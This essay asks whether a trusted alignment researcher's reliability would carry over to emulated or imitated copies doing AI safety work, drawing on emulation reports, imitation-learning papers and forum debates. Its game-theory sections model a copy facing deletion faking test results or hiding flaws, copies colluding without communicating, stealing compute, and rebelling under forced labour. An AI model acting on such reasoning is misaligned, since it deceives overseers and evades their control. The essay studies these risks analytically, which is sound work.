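# Whether a person's trustworthiness transfers to an emulation placed in unprecedented circumstances

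## The question and the three circumstances at issue

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would reproduce a particular person's mind in software by simulating the workings of their brain. Nobody has done it for a human being. It comes up in discussions of AI safety because it seems to offer a way to copy people whom others already trust. Suppose an alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) has worked carefully for twenty years, admitted her mistakes and kept other people's secrets. A laboratory scans her brain, starts a thousand copies, and sets them to work on the safety of its next AI system. The copies know that they are emulations, that the laboratory will erase most of them when the work ends, and that their reports will strongly influence whether it goes ahead with the system. The researcher earned her trust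 as a biological person with a career, friends and a reputation to protect. The copies have her memories and habits but little of what surrounded them, and the question is whether they would still behave as she did.

### Emulations, imitations and their uses

Two different kinds of program could count as a copy of her. An emulation reproduces a person's mind by simulating their brain. An imitation is a program that engineers train on records of a person's behavior, such as emails, talks and code reviews, to act as that person would. In both cases, the biological person is the original.

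*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction. It counts a model as an emulation only if the model produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. A model that only matches the outputs is a simulation, a category that would include imitations. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain. The same problem applies to conduct. Nothing in the researcher's emails covers being one of a thousand copies, so an imitation would have to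 extrapolate, while an emulation would respond through the same causal processes as her brain, though those processes might not cope well with the situation.

Both kinds of copy rest on the hope that a sufficiently faithful copy of a safe person would also be safe. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo whose author worked with an AI model, the most common proposal is to copy trusted people and run the copies at digital speed through a critical period. Other proposals are to start from an emulation and gradually make it more intelligent, or to study one as a working example of human values. The physician Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, came to the subject for a related reason. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), he recalls thinking that AI models might share human values if people could pass on thought and behavior directly from their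 brains, though he is now less sure.

The memo describes the economics of emulation as hopeless. It estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, while running at no more than about five times human speed. At 20,000 chips each, the thousand copies in the example would need 20 million chips, half the world total the memo projects for the end of 2026. These are rough estimates, and the AI model did much of the arithmetic. Still, the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run well over a thousand instances of a leading language model. If anyone sets copies of trusted people to work on AI safety in the next decade, the copies will almost certainly be imitations rather than emulations.

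### How far off a human emulation is

Schons estimates that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s if things go well, with error bars of 20 to 50 years, and will cost tens of billions of dollars. That estimate applies only if someone first emulates a brain of under a million neurons. The Allen Institute, a research organization in Seattle, also gives "a few decades" for humans in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), and three to eight years for the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish. The two forecasts are not independent, because the institute is describing the same report, which one of its investigators co-wrote.

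An emulation needs recordings of neurons at work, a map of how they connect, and a computer model that fits both. Zanichelli and colleagues find all three far from ready at human scale:

- Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, one by one. The best coverage is about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, which has some 300.
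- Complete wiring maps exist for the worm and the adult fruit fly. In humans the largest volume mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007 percent of the brain, and proofreaders have finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.
- Human-scale computer models exist only as feasibility tests. In the largest, as Schons describes it, a team at Fudan University in 2024 simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 processors, at 1/120th of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. The team had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan.

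News stories in 2026 gave a more optimistic picture. In March the startup Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company plans to emulate a mouse within two years, and noted that the brain model is based on a 2024 paper. Eon's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly a work in progress. A map of the male fly's central nervous system followed, with over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and then a wave of videos in which virtual flies played computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how the demonstrations worked and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. A wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not how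 strong each connection is, how long signals take to cross it, or the electrical properties of the cells. Work on humans also continues. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts about the plan's feasibility and usefulness.

Even the late 2040s may be too early for the example, which requires an emulation of this particular researcher. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because builders will have to pool data from many brains, and his dates do not cover a model with one person's memories and personality. Most existing models also hold the connections between neurons fixed, so they cannot learn, and a copy that forgot everything after a few minutes would be of little use in a research program.

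### Bad copies and bad bets on people

Trust in a copy can fail because the copying went wrong, which this report calls copying failure. According to the 2026 memo, slight errors in the rules by which an emulation's connections change over time would probably have something like the effect of long-term drug use. The person would still be recognizable, but their learning, emotional control and personality would have shifted. A worse error could leave the copy "effectively drunk or insane".

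Trust can also fail when the copy is perfect. For example, the copy might lie to the laboratory in a situation where the original would have told the same lie. This is personal failure, and better scanning cannot fix it, since a more exact copy only reproduces the weakness more exactly. The memo's author briefly doubts that even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in such unusual circumstances, and adds that developers can inspect a language model more deeply, and test it harder, than they can a person.

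In principle, one could tell the two failures apart by putting the original in the copy's position and seeing what she did, but nobody could run that test. Current scanning methods destroy the brain, and no biological person can be one of a thousand interchangeable programs. A laboratory that caught a copy lying could not tell which failure was responsible. Personal failure is the harder problem to engineer away, and the question here is whether a faithful copy's conduct would change anyway. Present-day imitations cannot be assumed to be faithful, so any test of them mixes both failures.

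### Trustworthiness and the record

A trustworthy person is disposed to do what others have entrusted them to do, even when they could benefit from breaking that trust and no one would notice. Someone who behaves well only when observed may be reliable for decades without being trustworthy in this sense.

The record of the original's reliability covers only what others observed, so it is limited evidence. It leaves out most of the unseen choices, which matter most, although some surface later, as when an auditor reopens old files. A twenty-year record is also weaker evidence than its length suggests, because its strength depends on how often the person stood to gain from a breach. In a quiet research career, that might be half a dozen times.

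In one entry in the record, the researcher found a bug that invalidated a result she had published a year earlier, and she told everyone. She may have cared whether the result was true, or she may have expected a rival to find the bug within months because the code was public. Both explanations fit the record equally well, but they predict different behavior once nobody else can see the code. Reliability that rests on values should persist when nobody is watching, while reliability that rests on incentives such as reputation, law and relationships lasts as long as those incentives do, and somebody would have to rebuild them for a copy.

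Most people behave well because of a mixture of values and external incentives, and the two are harder to separate than the example suggests. A habit that began as fear of getting caught can persist after the fear is gone. Loyalty to colleagues is a value, but it depends on having colleagues. Good values also don't guarantee obedience. A person who follows instructions because she cares about the outcome has a reason to break them once she becomes convinced that they lead to disaster.

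Transfer, then, is the original's reliability holding for the copy in circumstances that the record does not contain.

### Disposability, leverage and deletion

Three unprecedented circumstances stand out. An emulation may know that it is disposable because the laboratory can start another copy from the same file. It may have leverage, meaning that its choices could alter a very large outcome, here the course of AI development. And it may face deletion, the permanent erasure of the running copy and everything it has learned since it started. These circumstances can occur separately. For example, a laboratory could archive disposable copies without ever deleting them, or schedule a unique emulation for deletion.

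| Circumstance | Ordinary supports it removes or weakens | Supports and pressures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing one is a disposable copy | A personal reputation, career and income; family and friends, who may not accept the copy as the same person; a settled place in law; colleagues with independent judgment | Complete logs of the copy's work; repeated tests from the same starting state; a reputation shared with every other copy |
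| Holding leverage over AI development | Penalties in proportion to the gain from a breach; institutions strong enough to impose them afterward; experience with stakes of that size | Closer scrutiny; a heavier sense of responsibility; a moral case for breaking the rules |
| Facing deletion | Later rewards and punishments; continued dealings with the same people | A wish to finish well; a motive to survive that may conflict with the task |

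Disposability also has advantages for the laboratory. It could run a copy through the same Monday morning fifty times with a different temptation each time, which no employer could do with the researcher herself. A copy that knows this can never be sure that a chance to cheat is real, which gives it a new incentive to behave, although good behavior in such tests then reveals less about its values. Because all the copies began in the same state, catching one cheating is also evidence about the other 999, so a copy that cares about the project has their standing to protect as well as its own. But the copies also share all the researcher's blind spots, which makes them poor reviewers of one another's work.

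How much leverage copies would have is open to dispute. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* gives two reasons why emulations might become very powerful: they could run on faster hardware, and people could copy them repeatedly. The memo's figures weaken both reasons, at least early on, since they allow only modest speed and, at one percent of the world's AI chips, a few dozen copies. But even a single copy could have leverage because of its position. In the example, the laboratory acts on what the copies report, so one copy that hid a flaw could change what gets built. The number of copies would matter more if security were poor. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, and more likely to destabilize world politics if thieves can easily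 take it. By the same logic, a copy able to steal computing time could run more of itself.

Deletion gives the copy a stake in its work that the original never had, because finishing the job may lead to its own end. How much this matters depends largely on whether the copy minds ending while others like it continue. In the example, all three circumstances occur together and their effects compound. Leverage increases what the copy could gain from a breach of trust, and deletion means that no one could punish it afterward. Evidence about only one circumstance could therefore easily understate the change in conduct.

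### The evidence available

No emulation yet exists of a person with a long record of conduct, so the available evidence is indirect. Theoretical arguments can show what would have to be true for reliability to transfer, but not whether it is true of a given person. One could also ask the original beforehand what her copy would do, and studies that compare people's predictions of their own behavior with what they later did indicate how accurate her answer would be.

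Experiments that change people's situation or give them power measure how much their conduct changes, but these experiments are usually short and low-stakes, and the subjects go home afterward. Real careers involve higher stakes. Some trusted people have gained extraordinary power, and many have worked through the last months of a job, but they all kept their bodies and families and remained subject to the law. Tests of AI systems are closest in form, because researchers can tell a model that they are about to replace it and observe what it does. However, such a model is usually not a copy of a person, and when an imitation of a real person misbehaves, the cause may be errors in the copying.

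## Arguments from a person's record to a copy's conduct

In machine learning, an agent's policy gives the probability of each action it might take in every situation it could meet, where a situation includes everything the agent remembers at that moment. A perfect copy of the alignment researcher has her policy. If she has a one in ten thousand chance of hiding a flaw in some situation, the copy has the same chance, so it is exactly as trustworthy as she is.

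The simplest argument for transfer is that a copy will do what the original person would have done in its place. If a researcher would have been cautious on waking up as a program, the copy will be cautious too. This argument is hard to fault. It needs no theory of human character, and it covers situations that nobody has thought of. It does not apply to an AI system trained from scratch, because there is no person whose conduct the system should match.

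Defenders of transfer can add that people often judge character well from limited evidence. A board that appoints a finance director has usually never seen her in charge of so much money. Its members look at how she responded to other temptations, what reasons she gave, and whether she noticed when a case was unusual. The alignment researcher was honest with rivals, students and funders, who put quite different pressures on her. The most likely explanation may be something general about her, which the copy would share.

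### What a clean record can show

A copy with the same policy as the original will do what she would do in the same situation. This does not imply that either would act there as she did in other situations, which are all her record covers. She was never one of a thousand erasable programs, so nobody knows what she, or her copy, would do as one. Engineers face the same problem, which they call distribution shift, whenever they rely on a system in situations that differ from those in which it was trained or tested. A program that recognizes pedestrians by day may miss them at night, and daytime tests would not reveal this.

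Suppose observers have watched the researcher on a thousand occasions when she could have broken a trust, and she never did. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if an event hasn't occurred in n trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below about 3/n, which here is 0.3 percent. If her true rate were 0.3 percent, the chance of a thousand clean occasions in a row would be 0.997 to the power 1,000, or about 5 percent. At any higher rate, her record would be even less likely.

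The calculation assumes that the occasions were independent, that her chance of a breach was the same each time, and that observers would have noticed any breach. If half of all breaches would have escaped notice, the bound doubles to 0.6 percent. If only six of the thousand occasions involved a real temptation, the relevant sample is those six, and the bound on her breach rate when tempted is 39 percent.

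Suppose that 2 percent of the occasions she meets from now on are of a kind that the record lacks, and that she commits a breach on 10 percent of these and on 0.1 percent of ordinary occasions.

| Kind of occasion | Number in 10,000 | Breach rate | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 0.1% | 9.8 |
| New | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.298% | 29.8 |

The new kind of occasion accounts for about two thirds of the breaches, although only one occasion in fifty is of that kind. The thousand clean occasions would not have revealed this. At a rate of 0.1 percent, she had a 37 percent chance of getting through them without a breach, whatever her rate on the new kind. Nearly everything the copies meet is of the new kind, so their overall rate would be close to 10 percent, a hundred times her ordinary one. To be confident that the rate on the new kind was below 1 percent,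 somebody would have to watch about 300 such occasions and see no breach.

The 10 percent figure is invented, and her record is also compatible with a figure lower than her ordinary rate. A person who knows that a great deal depends on her may take more care.

How much a person's record tells us about her copy depends on which situations count as the same kind. If a copy's report on a dangerous AI system is another case of admitting an awkward result, the thousand occasions on which she was honest are direct evidence, but hardly any of them are relevant if the decisive feature is that nobody can punish the copy afterward. Statistics cannot settle which description is right, because that requires an explanation of why she was honest. The record often fits several explanations, as with the bug she once reported in her own work.

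### A guarantee for imitations

The argument from equal policies has a mathematical counterpart for imitations. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that learns to imitate a person, the demonstrator, while it is already acting. The program keeps a large set of candidate models of the demonstrator and ranks them by how well they fit her choices so far. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates assigns to that action. When the candidates differ, these minimum probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the program hands the decision back to the demonstrator. The program therefore takes an action on its own only when every leading candidate predicts that she might well do the same.

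In their toy example, the demonstrator chooses restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, and a client who gets the wrong mix of restaurants leaves for good. The program started with about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it queried the demonstrator an average of about 490 times per run, and no client left.

If an event would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time, the main theorem puts an upper limit on its probability when the imitator acts instead, provided that the demonstrator's true policy is among the candidates. Requests for help also become rarer over time. The theorem holds even in environments that never restart, where one mistake can change everything that follows. Cohen and colleagues stress that in the usual approach, where learning ends before use begins, the period of use "could lose all resemblance to the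 training phase".

This protects against copying failure but not against personal failure. If the researcher herself would hide a flaw in the new circumstances, hiding it is not unlikely under her policy, so the theorem allows for the imitation hiding it too.

The requests for help may matter more here than the theorem, because whenever the candidates disagree, the decision returns to a biological person who still has a career and a reputation. An emulation could hand decisions back to its original in this way only if the original had survived the scan.

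### Copies that fail together

A thousand copies also share whatever the record did not reveal. Suppose a well-informed observer puts the chance that the researcher would commit a breach in a certain situation at 10 percent, because he cannot tell what she is like. If a thousand different people faced that situation, each with an independent 10 percent chance, about 100 would commit the breach, and the number would almost certainly fall between 70 and 130. With a thousand copies of her, the average is also 100, but the likely outcomes are that none of them commit the breach or that all of them do.

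Whether that is good or bad for the laboratory depends on how many breaches it takes to do harm. If a single defector could do harm, say by smuggling out a dangerous file, the copies are the better choice, because the chance of a breach is 10 percent among them and practically certain among a thousand independent people. But a flaw in an AI system stays hidden only if every reviewer keeps quiet. A thousand independent reviewers would almost certainly include someone who spoke up, whereas there is a 10 percent chance that none of the copies would.

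Real copies would not be entirely uniform. Part of the 10 percent might be chance in the decision itself, as when a person is so torn that a bad night's sleep could tip her either way, and then some copies would fail and others would not. Copies would also grow apart as they did different work and formed different memories. A laboratory could reduce the risk further by copying several people. If two originals each have an independent 10 percent chance of failing, both fail in only 1 percent of cases. But their failures are unlikely to be fully independent, because people whom one laboratory trusts probably resemble one another, and their copies would all face the same strange circumstances.

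### Humanity's record

If one person's record is too thin, one could use the record of all humanity instead. Cohen and Hutter (2025) do this in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, where they argue that an advanced AI that learned to imitate people is very unlikely to gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few people who did would accept extinction. A program that did both would be easy to tell apart from any human, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate people well.

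Most of the paper answers six arguments for the opposite view. In several of them, a subroutine that helps the program predict people acquires its own goals and takes control of the program's behavior. Cohen and Hutter reply, for instance, that if such a subroutine helped only by letting the honest imitation through, further training would tend to replace it with something simpler, though they admit that this argument is not conclusive. All six arguments concern imitations that depart from the people they imitate, so for a faithful copy, only the claims about what humans have done and would accept remain.

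The economist's distinction between ability and preference is enough to cast doubt on the first of those claims. Matthew Barnett drew it in April 2024, when the paper was still a preprint, in a comment on Grilo's Effective Altruism Forum post of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Barnett wrote that no human has ever controlled humanity because no human has ever been able to, which leaves open what people would do if they could. There are therefore no clean trials, so the rule of three gives no bound. Barnett agreed that imitations would probably be safe, but only because he doubted that imitation would give them godlike powers, and he thought it unsound to rely on an AI's weakness in the long run.

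One of the paper's replies has the same limitation. Someone might worry that an imitation of human writing, partway through a story about a superintelligence, would continue it by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the human author it imitates could not write a plan that worked. This answer relies on the author's inability, so it is less reassuring about a copy with real leverage.

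Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper, gave Barnett three main answers:

- Wealth and power bring diminishing returns. Somebody with $10 million has little reason to take large risks to reach $10 trillion, and would do better for family and friends by putting the money into index funds. A good imitation would share this attitude.
- People usually gain power gradually, so a good imitation would be wary of gaining it fast.
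- There would be many imitations at once, and inventions tend to spread through the economy, so no single imitation would be likely to get far ahead of the others.

Barnett accepted that diminishing returns would discourage very large risks. He said the gradual growth of human power again reflects what people can do rather than what they want. He would be surprised if fewer than 10 percent of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could keep and spend it. Grilo thought very few would, but neither of them had data.

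Grilo's answers are weaker for the copies in the laboratory than for AI in general. The laboratory gives the copies leverage on the first day, so they do not acquire it gradually. A thousand copies of one woman do not check one another as a thousand different imitations might. Diminishing returns apply to what a person wants for herself. Someone with ten million dollars may stop caring about the next million, but there is no obvious point at which a strong conviction about how AI development ought to go would be satisfied. Grilo also conceded that a random human suddenly gaining control over everyone would create a significant risk of tyranny, though he thought such a sudden gain was very unlikely.

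The claim that few people would accept extinction is stronger, because it depends on what people want rather than what they have managed to do. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in the same discussion that some people do want extinction, or at least mass death, and that somebody might imitate them. Grilo replied that such groups could not afford to train the leading models, and that most people who argue for a smaller population would never kill anyone to get it. A laboratory can largely avoid the problem by choosing whom it copies.

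But avoiding extinction is a far lower standard than being trustworthy. A copy that hid a flaw, falsified a test or stole computing time would be acting as many people do, without trying to rule the world. Cohen and Hutter's reasoning also implies that a program that imitated people well would sometimes lie in reports, because people sometimes do. The laboratory guards against this by choosing whom to copy, so the argument again depends on that person's record.

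Any imitation that a laboratory is likely to build soon would also differ from the kind the paper discusses. Cohen and Hutter limit their reassurance to programs that learn only to imitate, and they say that agents that plan over the long term to earn a reward are dangerous. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading language models as a mixture, trained to earn rewards but penalized for straying too far from a base model that only predicts. It identifies problems with this safeguard when the base model merely predicts what a trusted agent would do. An imitation of the researcher built on such a model might therefore fall outside even the narrow claim about extinction.

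### Human values in unfamiliar situations

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, offered a reason to expect a good person to behave badly in a strange situation. Machine-learning systems often fail under distribution shift, and he saw no reason to expect human values to hold up better. He had once thought of human moral failures as like software bugs that show up in rare cases, but he came to suspect that people behave sensibly only within a small, ill-defined range of situations and often behave badly outside it. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page on the subject, quotes a comparison of a human to a badly designed AI that is "only 'safe' in the sense of having passed certain tests" on a very narrow range of inputs.

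In one of Dai's examples, a player discovers that her computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. She must decide whether she may shut the game down, and whether it matters if she saves it first, intends to resume it, or knows that identical creatures are running on another machine. Never shutting it down isn't a safe choice either, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. Dai doubted that gut feelings, which people form in a narrow range of circumstances, could answer such questions. A copy of the researcher would have to answer similar questions about itself and the other 999 copies.

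Dai's critics disagreed with one another. The commenter cousin_it trusted gut feelings more than reflection, because a person whose grand theory calls for mass killing may still recoil from it. Another researcher put more faith in explicit reasoning, because it has already served people well in environments far from those in which humans evolved and lets them notice when a situation is beyond their competence. Dai answered that reasoning is itself vulnerable to very persuasive but wrong arguments, and he suggested cults and Nazism as cases where people had exploited this weakness. He accepted that instinct and reasoning can check each other, except when both err in the same direction or when a person is confident enough in one to override the other.

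Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose proposal has people supervise the training of AI systems, thought there was little dispute that some situations make people behave badly. He doubted that the comparison with machine learning added much, since the available remedies are so different, and he gave the problem lower priority than building AI systems that try to do what their users want. Because most human weaknesses cannot be removed, he recommended training the supervisors to make failures less likely and using them in ways that tolerate the remaining failures. A laboratory could treat copies the same way, planning for some breaches instead of relying entirely on the original's character.

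Nobody in the exchange had measured the range of sensible behavior, and Dai's view that it is small is a conjecture. Modern cities differ enormously from the world in which humans evolved, yet most people in them keep most of their promises. But people made that change over many generations and adjusted their laws and customs as they went, while a copy would go through its change overnight.

### A familiar environment for the copy

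Dai proposed changing the situation rather than the person. Emulated people could live together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment. They would not have to face strange new experiences before they were ready, and nobody outside could manipulate them. A powerful AI could then take its ultimate goals from whatever these people would conclude after long reflection. Dai expected this to require too much computing power, so he suggested that the AI learn from ordinary humans in the meantime and work out the sheltered people's conclusions once it could.

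The laboratory moves the copy back into circumstances that the original's record covers, rather than applying that record to new circumstances.

One researcher objected that sheltered people may judge badly about things they have never lived through. The journalist Christopher Hitchens considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it himself. Christiano and Dai replied that sheltered people could choose to have such experiences when they felt ready, and the researcher withdrew the objection. Another commenter raised an objection that is harder to answer. The emulated people would have all the weaknesses of real ones, so their good conduct would depend on their surroundings, and removing them from those surroundings would end it. A sheltered copy might also work out that it is in a simulation and behave differently as a result,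 but that concern belongs with the copy's incentives.

Sheltering the thousand copies from unfamiliar circumstances conflicts with their job. The laboratory could give them offices, colleagues and weekends, but it wants them to judge a new and possibly dangerous AI system, which is itself unfamiliar. A familiar office also doesn't reduce their influence, because the laboratory will still act on their reports. If the laboratory concealed how much depends on those reports, the copies would have to decide which flaws are serious without knowing what the system is for, and a copy that discovered the deception would have good reason to stop trusting the laboratory.

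Giving the researcher's copy company would also take many chips. At 20,000 chips each, a village of fifty emulated people would need a million. Imitations of friends and colleagues would need far fewer, but they would work only if the copy did not notice the difference.

### Human desires and alignment with others

Roger Dearnaley's *3. Uploading* (2023) disputes the premise that a copy of a human being is safe because it has human values. Dearnaley argues that having human desires, as Joseph Stalin did, is very different from caring about other people's. If people were aligned with one another, they would never have needed police or locks. He thinks most people are not quite as badly misaligned as an AI that cares only about making paperclips, because they have a conscience, but they fall far short of what he means by an aligned agent. Such an agent would have no self-interest and would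 want to survive only to go on helping, a standard that even devoted parents do not meet.

Dearnaley concludes that uploads, his word for emulations and for very close imitations, are not aligned with humanity or with each other. He would not trust even the best of them with superhuman abilities, and he cites the old saying that power corrupts, a claim that needs experimental testing. People of ordinary ability behave tolerably because a legal system can catch and punish them. Uploads that could think faster, copy themselves and improve their own minds would need a legal system more capable than they are, and he sees no way to run one without an aligned AI. Proposals to use copies of trusted people for alignment research would put uploading first, but he thinks somebody has to solve alignment before it would be safe to upload anyone. He considers uploading a lot more dangerous than AI.

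Dearnaley's standard is much higher than the one at issue here. A client can trust an accountant who has a mortgage, a temper and a wish to retire early, as long as she keeps honest books. His historical evidence comes from autocrats, and he notes that they may be a biased sample because people who fight their way to absolute power are unusual to begin with. A laboratory would choose its originals more carefully. Early emulations would also lack some of the advantages he fears, since on the 2026 memo's figures they would be neither very fast nor cheap to multiply.

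His point about police and locks is harder to answer. The researcher earned her good record in a society that had both. A laboratory that picks the most reliable people it can find is picking those who behaved best while subject to laws, employers and watchful neighbors, and some of them may have behaved well because of those constraints. More careful selection does not help, because every candidate's record comes from the same conditions.

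Readers of the post suggested controlling the copies instead of trusting them. One proposed that a laboratory with full access to an emulation's workings could monitor and edit it until it was safer than an AI system that nobody understands, and called this dystopian but worth doing if human survival depended on it. Another said operators could switch off copies that caused trouble, or copy them less often. These measures might well make a copy safer to use, but editing changes the policy it shared with the original person. After enough editing, that person's record would no longer be evidence about the copy, even in ordinary situations.

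## Incentives and loyalties of a copy that expects deletion

Suppose the laboratory leaves its copies of the researcher unedited. On Friday afternoon, one of them learns that its project is over and that the laboratory will erase it at six o'clock. It has one report left to file. It could run the last, tedious batch of tests, or it could spend its remaining hours on a mathematical puzzle and write that the tests went fine.

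The original would have run the tests, if only because a colleague might ask about them on Monday. The copy expects to be deleted before then, so it lacks that incentive. Game theory shows what a copy that cared only about its own rewards would do, and how much it would have to care about someone else to act differently.

### Cooperation without a next round

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so in a single round two self-interested players both defect and get 1 point each instead of 3. Here, the copy cooperates by doing honest work, and the laboratory cooperates by trusting the copy and treating it decently.

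Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Let d be the weight a player gives the next round compared with the present one, so that a point is worth d if it comes one round later, d² if it comes two rounds later, and so on. Cooperating throughout is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + ..., which adds up to 3/(1 − d). Defecting now brings 5 points at once and 1 point in every later round, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when

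3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 0.5.

On Friday afternoon the copy's d is zero, because it has no next round. Faking the tests is worth 5 and running them is worth 3. This is an end-of-horizon effect, a change in how an agent behaves when it knows its dealings with others are about to end. Politicians in their last permitted term face a milder version.

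In theory, the copy loses its incentive to work honestly before Friday. If both sides know that it will cheat on Friday whatever happens, honest work on Thursday earns it nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to Monday. Real players in laboratory games may not reason that far ahead. The laboratory could keep the deletion date secret. If the copy would otherwise give the next round a weight of 0.9, a chance x of deletion before then lowers that weight to 0.9(1 − x), which stays above 0.5 as long as x is below about 44 percent.

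### Caring about those who remain

The copy may care about what happens to the researcher, if she survived the scan, or to the copies that the laboratory will keep. Let w be the weight it gives their future rewards compared with its own. If the laboratory catches it cheating, it stops trusting them, and they get 1 point a round instead of 3. Honest work on Friday is then worth 3 + w(3d + 3d² + ...), and cheating is worth 5 + w(d + d² + ...). Cheating gains the copy 2 points and costs the others 2 points in every later round, a loss that the copy values at 2wd/(1 − d). It therefore has reason to stay honest when

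w ≥ (1 − d)/d.

If d is 0.9, w only needs to be about 0.11, so a copy that cared about the others a ninth as much as about itself would run the tests. The threshold is this low because a single afternoon's gain is small compared with losing trust over a long future.

The calculation assumes that the laboratory is certain to detect the breach and to blame those who remain. If the chance of that is p, the required weight is 1/p times as large. It also rises in proportion to what the copy gains by cheating. With d still at 0.9, the copy needs at least these weights to stay honest:

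| Reward for a breach (honest work pays 3) | Certain to be detected and blamed on the others | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 3.89 |
| 50 | 2.61 | 5.22 | 26.1 |

A weight above 1 means the copy would have to care more about the others than about itself. Skipping some tests belongs in the top row. A breach that could change the course of AI development belongs in the bottom row or below it. Affection for the remaining copies is unlikely to prevent such a breach, particularly if it is hard to detect.

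A copy might also reason that the others will decide as it does. If a thousand copies each fake a report and the laboratory has a 1 percent chance of catching each one, the chance that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99 percent. A copy that thinks this way should expect the laboratory to find out, even with weak checks. But the same reasoning would also help copies conspire, because a copy that wanted to hide a flaw could expect the others to hide it too without communicating.

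The derivation describes reliability that depends on incentives, so it does not apply to a person who is loyal for loyalty's own sake. It also does not establish how much of the researcher's reliability depended on incentives. The points are supposed to include everything a player cares about. If betraying the laboratory would bother the copy as much as losing c points, cheating is worth 5 − c, and once c is above 2 the copy runs the tests even if it has no future and does not care about anyone else's. A dislike of betrayal can also be real but limited. With c at 10, the copy would turn down a reward of 12 but take one of 50. Some people would not weigh the betrayal against a reward at all.

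### Loyalty to the original

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, the AI safety researcher Cole Wyeth distinguishes two claims about whether a copy would care about its original. Weak upload sufficiency is the claim that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original, so that even if it became the most powerful agent in the world, it would protect the original and try to prevent its own successors from harming her. Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that near-perfect alignment between the two is possible, even to the point where the emulation acts only on the desires its original had before the scan. Wyeth is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one approximately holds for some people but not all.

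His reasons come mainly from his own case. He cares roughly equally about future versions of himself, whether they run on a brain or a computer, and he expects this to remain almost as true after the emulation and the original separate. He thinks that as an emulation he would feel sentimental about his original, and that they would share projects, such as protecting his family and friends. He says, half seriously, that he already avoids squashing bugs as practice for not turning against himself.

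Wyeth also describes conditions in which this loyalty could fail:

- Forced labor: if the original made the emulation work constantly for no reward, it might try to escape and take over the original's life.
- Torture: it could probably make almost any emulation act against its original.
- Extreme speed: an emulation running 10,000 times faster than everything around it might go insane.
- Drift: unless somebody prevented it, the emulation's thinking would gradually move away from the original's, and near-perfect alignment would decay into mild concern or something worse.

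A reader objected to Wyeth that his own values had changed in ten years, so a much faster copy would soon diverge. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the changes in their values, and that he couldn't imagine hating his past self enough to let anyone kill that earlier self. The reader thought this endorsement was mostly a tautology, since the person giving it already holds the new values. He could imagine a version of himself after centuries of drift that would horrify him.

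Two of the exceptions hardly apply to the copy that will be erased on Friday. It has had little time to drift, and by the 2026 memo's figures it would not run very fast. Forced labor is much harder to rule out. A laboratory that starts a copy on Monday, works it all week without pay and erases it on Friday comes close to what Wyeth says might provoke an emulation to rebel.

Wyeth is describing loyalty to the original, whereas trustworthiness here means loyalty to what the laboratory has entrusted to the copy. The two coincide when a breach would hurt the researcher, for instance by ruining her reputation. But a copy could be loyal to her and still betray the laboratory if she died in the scan, or if it decides that the laboratory has treated her badly. Weak upload sufficiency also doesn't specify how much a typical emulation cares. "A little" could be less than 0.11, and Wyeth doesn't defend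 the weak claim because he has seen no solid argument against it. He has more information than anyone else on which to base his expectations about his own emulation, but he also has an obvious wish to think well of himself.

### Values that refer to oneself

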